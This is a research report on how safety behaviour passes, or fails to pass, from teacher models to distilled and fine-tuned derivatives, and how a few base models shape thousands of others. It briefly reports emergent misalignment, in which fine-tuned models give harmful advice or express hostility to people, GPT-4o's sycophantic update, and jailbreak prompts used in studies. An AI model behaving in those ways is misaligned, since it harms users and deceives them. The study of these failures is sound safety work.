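The test should have favoured AI feedback, because the judge that supplied the training preferences also graded the final answers. A toy problem with 100 possible answers suggests why imitating the teacher still worked better. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. With AI feedback, the judge can only rank what the student writes, which is rarely as good as the teacher's typical answer.

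Sharma and colleagues do not extend the conclusion to human feedback, since people are better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. The result does, though, support the premise that smaller models can inherit helpfulness from a strong model's examples alone. It is less relevant to safety. GPT-4 did the grading, and it may favour student models that have picked up its style.

### What laboratories distil in 2026

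AI companies still use their own large models to train smaller ones. According to Hugging Face, Google uses a large instruction-tuned teacher model in Gemma 3's post-training, and Qwen's developers align their small models to a large one by on-policy distillation.

The newer practice is to combine specialist models into one. Developers have found that skills from one stage of reinforcement learning tend to fade during the next, so they train separate copies of a base model in mathematics, coding or tool use, then use all of them to teach a single student model. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4 this way, and NVIDIA used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. GLM-5's developers use an earlier checkpoint of the model as the teacher, to recover abilities that later stages eroded. For its Composer 2.5 model, the coding company Cursor adds a hint to the prompt, then trains the model without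 the hint to match how it responds with the hint.

In these recipes the teacher is usually the same size as the student. This distillation preserves behaviour within one company's generation of models. Not every developer reports doing it. Lambert compared recipes and found no mention of multi-teacher distillation for Kimi K2.5.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), Lambert argues that the effect of distilling from another company's model is shrinking. He was replying to a claim that Chinese laboratories were using the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has said that DeepSeek and others used its models in a similar way, but Lambert thinks they used too few samples to matter much.

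By his account, such distillation matters mainly at the supervised stage, where a developer trains on roughly a million prompts with high-quality answers. It helps most when a model enters a new field, such as advanced physics. Long filtering and reinforcement learning follow, and as these have grown, imitated answers have contributed a smaller share of performance. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, since open projects have struggled to update their recipes to use the newest models.

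Lambert is giving a practitioner's judgment without measurements, and it is more about performance than conduct. He also says that some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude because next-token training teaches them clusters of words, which then appear regularly in their answers. A model can therefore repeat a teacher model's phrases even if it got little of its ability from the teacher.

At least one large developer, Microsoft AI (2026), reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 model learnt to reason without a teacher model, "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces", and that reinforcement learning also taught it to follow human preference and safety signals.

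### Whether students are as safe as their teachers

DeepSeek passed on R1's abilities to smaller models without repeating its safety training. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning using a safety reward model, which it had trained on 106,000 prompts that annotators marked as safe or unsafe. It made the smaller versions by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 of R1's answers, with no reinforcement learning and no documented safety training. Similarly, the small Qwen3-8B had none of the reinforcement learning that its teacher went through.

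The safety of a distilled model therefore depends on the answers it was trained on and the model it started from. Sources disagree about which model one of R1's distilled models started from. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* names the base Llama 3.1 8B, while *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) names the instruction-tuned version, which would already have learned some refusals that distillation could remove. The second study's team gave extra safety training to R1 and all six distilled models, rather than relying on the distilled models to inherit R1's safety training.

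In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by deliberately training three open models to refuse. They fine-tuned the models on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, then counted the models' unsafe replies to 3,150 other prompts.

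| Model | Unsafe replies before | Unsafe replies after training on o1-mini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | not trained |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

Every student started out less safe than the teacher, and none came closer to its level of safety. When the team repeated the training, Llama's change was not statistically significant, but Gemma's decline was large every time. The students also lost 4.6 to 7.8 points on a test of school mathematics. GPT-4o graded the replies, and its verdicts differed from those of human graders by 4.6% in a sample. That difference is larger than Qwen's increase but too small to explain Gemma's decline.

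Zhang and colleagues think the quality of the teacher's answers is part of the reason. A third of them were careful replies that engaged with a sensitive subject safely, rather than plain refusals. When the team removed such replies from the training data, the damage shrank or reversed, and the rate of unsafe replies fell for two of the models. A small student may learn from a nuanced reply that it should engage, without learning the judgment that made engaging safe. If so, approaches that depend on that judgment, such as GPT-5's safe completions, will be harder to pass down by imitation than flat refusals were.

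The team also suspects that student models magnify a teacher's weaknesses, as other researchers have found for social biases. However, a teacher that fails 3.1% of the time seems unlikely to account for much of Gemma's result.

A better teacher does not guarantee a safer student either. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied a method that trains models to reason about a safety policy before they answer. The students learnt this reasoning from teacher models of various sizes, some smaller than the students themselves. A safety gap remained between teacher and student, and it did not consistently grow or shrink with the teacher's size or capability. Students of weaker teachers did lose more general usefulness.

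### What further training does to released weights

A developer who fine-tunes an open model usually wants a better tool for some harmless job and has no reason to touch its refusals. They can weaken anyway. Budathoki and colleagues distilled larger models into smaller ones of the same family, using Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Both teacher and student had already been through their developers' safety training. The team tried two formats for the training text, the model's normal chat format and plain text without the markers that separate speakers. These are the students' rates of answering harmful requests on the test where each family lost most:

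| Student | Before | After, plain format | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The chat format also produced more useful students, so a developer who looked only at performance would choose the format that reduced safety more. An aligned teacher gave little protection. With the chat format, fine-tuning Gemma on the same data without a teacher took it to 53.2%, about the same as distillation.

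Budathoki and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the student's format. But in their Gemma results, the rate was about 18% when only the student used the chat format, 17% when only the teacher did, and 51% when both did, which suggests that the combination matters most. The study also compares each student with its own earlier version, so it measures how much of its alignment the student keeps rather than how much it inherits from its teacher.

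Closed models have the same problem when their owners let customers fine-tune them. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini still refused fairly often after fine-tuning but gave more toxic replies when it did answer, which counting refusals alone would have missed. After training on the harmless Dolly data, some of its replies contained threats or crude insults, which the original model never produced.

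Safety scores can also overstate the damage from fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for reading them alongside what a model can still do. A fine-tuned model might comply with a harmful request but produce an answer too muddled to help anyone.

In 2025 researchers described an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned capable chat models on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code whose security flaws the assistant did not mention, and the models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, giving harmful advice or expressing hostility to people. Under the persona selection theory that Forethought draws on, the model has taken on the character of someone who would write such code. A developer of a derivative model could cause this by accident with careless data, and would be unlikely to find it by testing only the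 narrow task.

Some of the lost behaviour is easy to restore if the developer has kept the original model. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes training with two teachers. The damaged model learns from the original aligned version on harmful prompts and from its own fine-tuned state on ordinary tasks. This restores its refusals without losing the new skill. Hugging Face describes how the company Thinking Machines used the checkpoint from before fine-tuning in a similar way. Neither method needs new human judgments, only prompts on which the original model already behaves well.

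Fine-tuned copies start with the alignment of the model they are built on, but they may not keep it. Every later developer therefore has to check that it is still there, and many have no particular reason to do so.

### How many models sit at the root

Hugging Face lets developers record which model theirs came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of the 18 that came directly from it, 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own. Some other families were nearly 40 generations deep.

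With so many steps, refusals have many chances to weaken, and the models' descriptive pages give users little help in finding out whether they have. A model's page is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have pages that mention automatic generation. Models from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, so different developers tend to change a model in the same direction. However, Laufer and colleagues compared labels such as licence, language and task, not the models' behaviour.

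Model family trees leave out much of the inheritance this section covers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, and Laufer and colleagues could use only the relations developers had logged. By those rules, DeepSeek's distilled Llama descends only from Meta's model, even though 800,000 answers from R1 shaped how it writes.

Even so, derivatives come from a small number of model families. A summer 2026 Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, growing by about 180 to 210 a day, and 82,506 of Google's. It puts Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen is more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Most derivatives are little used. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5%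 of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads.

The field depends on a few companies at any one time, but the company whose choices spread furthest changed twice in a little over two years. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and the new derivatives that developers made from them each month. European models, which in practice meant Mistral's, had 58% of new derivatives in January 2024. Meta's share peaked at 44% that August and had fallen to 11% by February 2026, while Qwen's rose from 1% to 69% over the two years. The 69% may be a temporary high, because Qwen3.5 came out the same month, but Qwen had held at least 40% since May 2025.

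Many organisations can train a model from scratch. Lambert and Brand list 24 that build notable open models, with 13 in China, nine in the United States and two in Europe, not counting closed developers such as Anthropic. Nobody appears to have published how many run their own preference training, or how many of those use human raters. Some of the 24 distil heavily, so probably fewer collect fresh human feedback at any scale, though the number able to do so may be growing. In a Thomson Reuters technical report, Bean, Seedat and colleagues write that people commonly see frontier development as limited to a few heavily funded players, and describe the resulting imbalance of power between developers and users.

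Character training, which developers use to give a model stable traits and a consistent manner, may be concentrated among fewer developers than other parts of alignment. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes it as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. Small developers can copy a published method for training reasoning more easily than one for training character, so they have more reason to keep the character of the model they build on.

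### When the base model is replaced

A company that has fine-tuned an open model to its own preferences loses that work when it switches to a better base model, unless it can carry the tuning over. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face raised the problem on X in March 2026. According to gu-log's blog post *Can Your Model Preferences Be 'Inherited'?*, Wolf thinks that most research on personalising models assumes a fixed base model, and that hardly anyone is seriously working on moving the results of reinforcement learning from one model to the next.

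How hard it is to carry alignment over to another model depends on what the company has kept. Example answers are only text, so the company can reuse them on any model, but a tuned set of parameters fits only the model it came from. With LoRA, the tuning is a small correction to the base model's parameters. Suppose one parameter is 2.0 in the base model and the correction adds 0.5, giving 2.5. If the company that made the model pretrains it a little further and the parameter becomes 2.1, the same correction gives 2.6, which may be close enough. In a newly pretrained model, the parameter in that position could have any value and may have an unrelated function.

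*Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) proposes a way to train corrections on an old version of a model so that they still work on an updated version without retuning. The paper tests this on models that their developers had updated by continued pretraining, so it would cover the easier case of a routine refresh but not a new generation. Subliminal learning has a similar limit, since it also needs two models with nearly the same starting point.

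Stored preference data falls somewhere between examples and parameters. The blog post treats it as locked to the old model, which is what the evidence for fresh feedback would suggest. Sharma and colleagues came across a result that points the other way. They took the AI-labelled comparisons they had made for Llama 7B and used them to train Mistral 7B, and the reverse. These are the win rates against the older GPT-3 model:

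| Model in training | Comparisons made for Llama 7B | Comparisons made for Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Mistral scored 2.6 points lower when trained on Llama's data than on its own, not much more than the margin of error, and Llama scored slightly higher on Mistral's data than on its own. The base model mattered far more than whose answers the data contained. The test was mild, because the two models were the same size and one answer in every pair came from the stronger teacher, whichever model the data was for. It also used the data directly for DPO, which doesn't move a model as far from its starting point as long reinforcement learning can. Still, the results suggest that for a company with modest ambitions, old comparisons are worth trying before it pays for new ones.

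The gu-log post also distinguishes tuning that expresses what a company wants, such as its tone of voice, from tuning that only corrects a weakness of the old model. If a company trained Llama 3 to be brief and the next model is already brief, the company has nothing to transfer. Applying the old correction anyway could make the new model curt.

A company could also use its old tuned model to teach the new one. That would carry over the tone, but the examples would come from a weaker model than the company could now use, a mistake that Sharma and colleagues found in popular datasets. Having a strong current model rewrite the old examples in the company's style might avoid this.

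Many users seem to put off switching to newer models. The AI Wire reports that by August, no model released in 2026 had reached Hugging Face's 25 most downloaded. Lambert and Brand warn that automated systems inflate download counts by fetching the same files repeatedly, so some downloads of older models come from old software running unattended. Others probably come from developers who would rather keep a model they have already tuned and tested. Their models then miss any safety improvements in the newer base models.

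### One set of choices in many models

If most developers build on a few models, the judgments of a few companies and their raters reach many products. This benefits users, who will see similar requests declined in similar ways when they switch between assistants built on Qwen, and testing bodies, which can learn something about thousands of models by examining one carefully. It also gives small developers safety training they could never have afforded.

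The drawback is that the models also share faults. Suppose there are 1,000 derivative models and each training process has a 5% chance of leaving in a dangerous weakness. If each developer had trained its model independently, about 50 models would almost certainly have the weakness. If all 1,000 inherit one developer's work, there is a 95% chance that none has it and a 5% chance that nearly all do. The expected number is 50 either way, but only in the inherited case could a single jailbreak work on nearly all the models.

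Shared training data has a similar effect even when models share no weights. Every model trained on UltraFeedback, whatever its family, was trained on GPT-4's ratings of answers, so if GPT-4 overrated long or confident replies, all of them were pushed towards producing such replies. Developers of derivative models can also introduce common faults if many of them fine-tune on the same popular datasets in the same chat format.

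A fault in a model spreads more easily to the models built on it than a later repair does. OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within about a day because it ran every copy of the model itself. A company that finds a fault in its open model can publish a corrected version, but that doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded or the models others have built from them. The developers of those models would each have to learn of the fault, switch to the corrected version and redo their own tuning.
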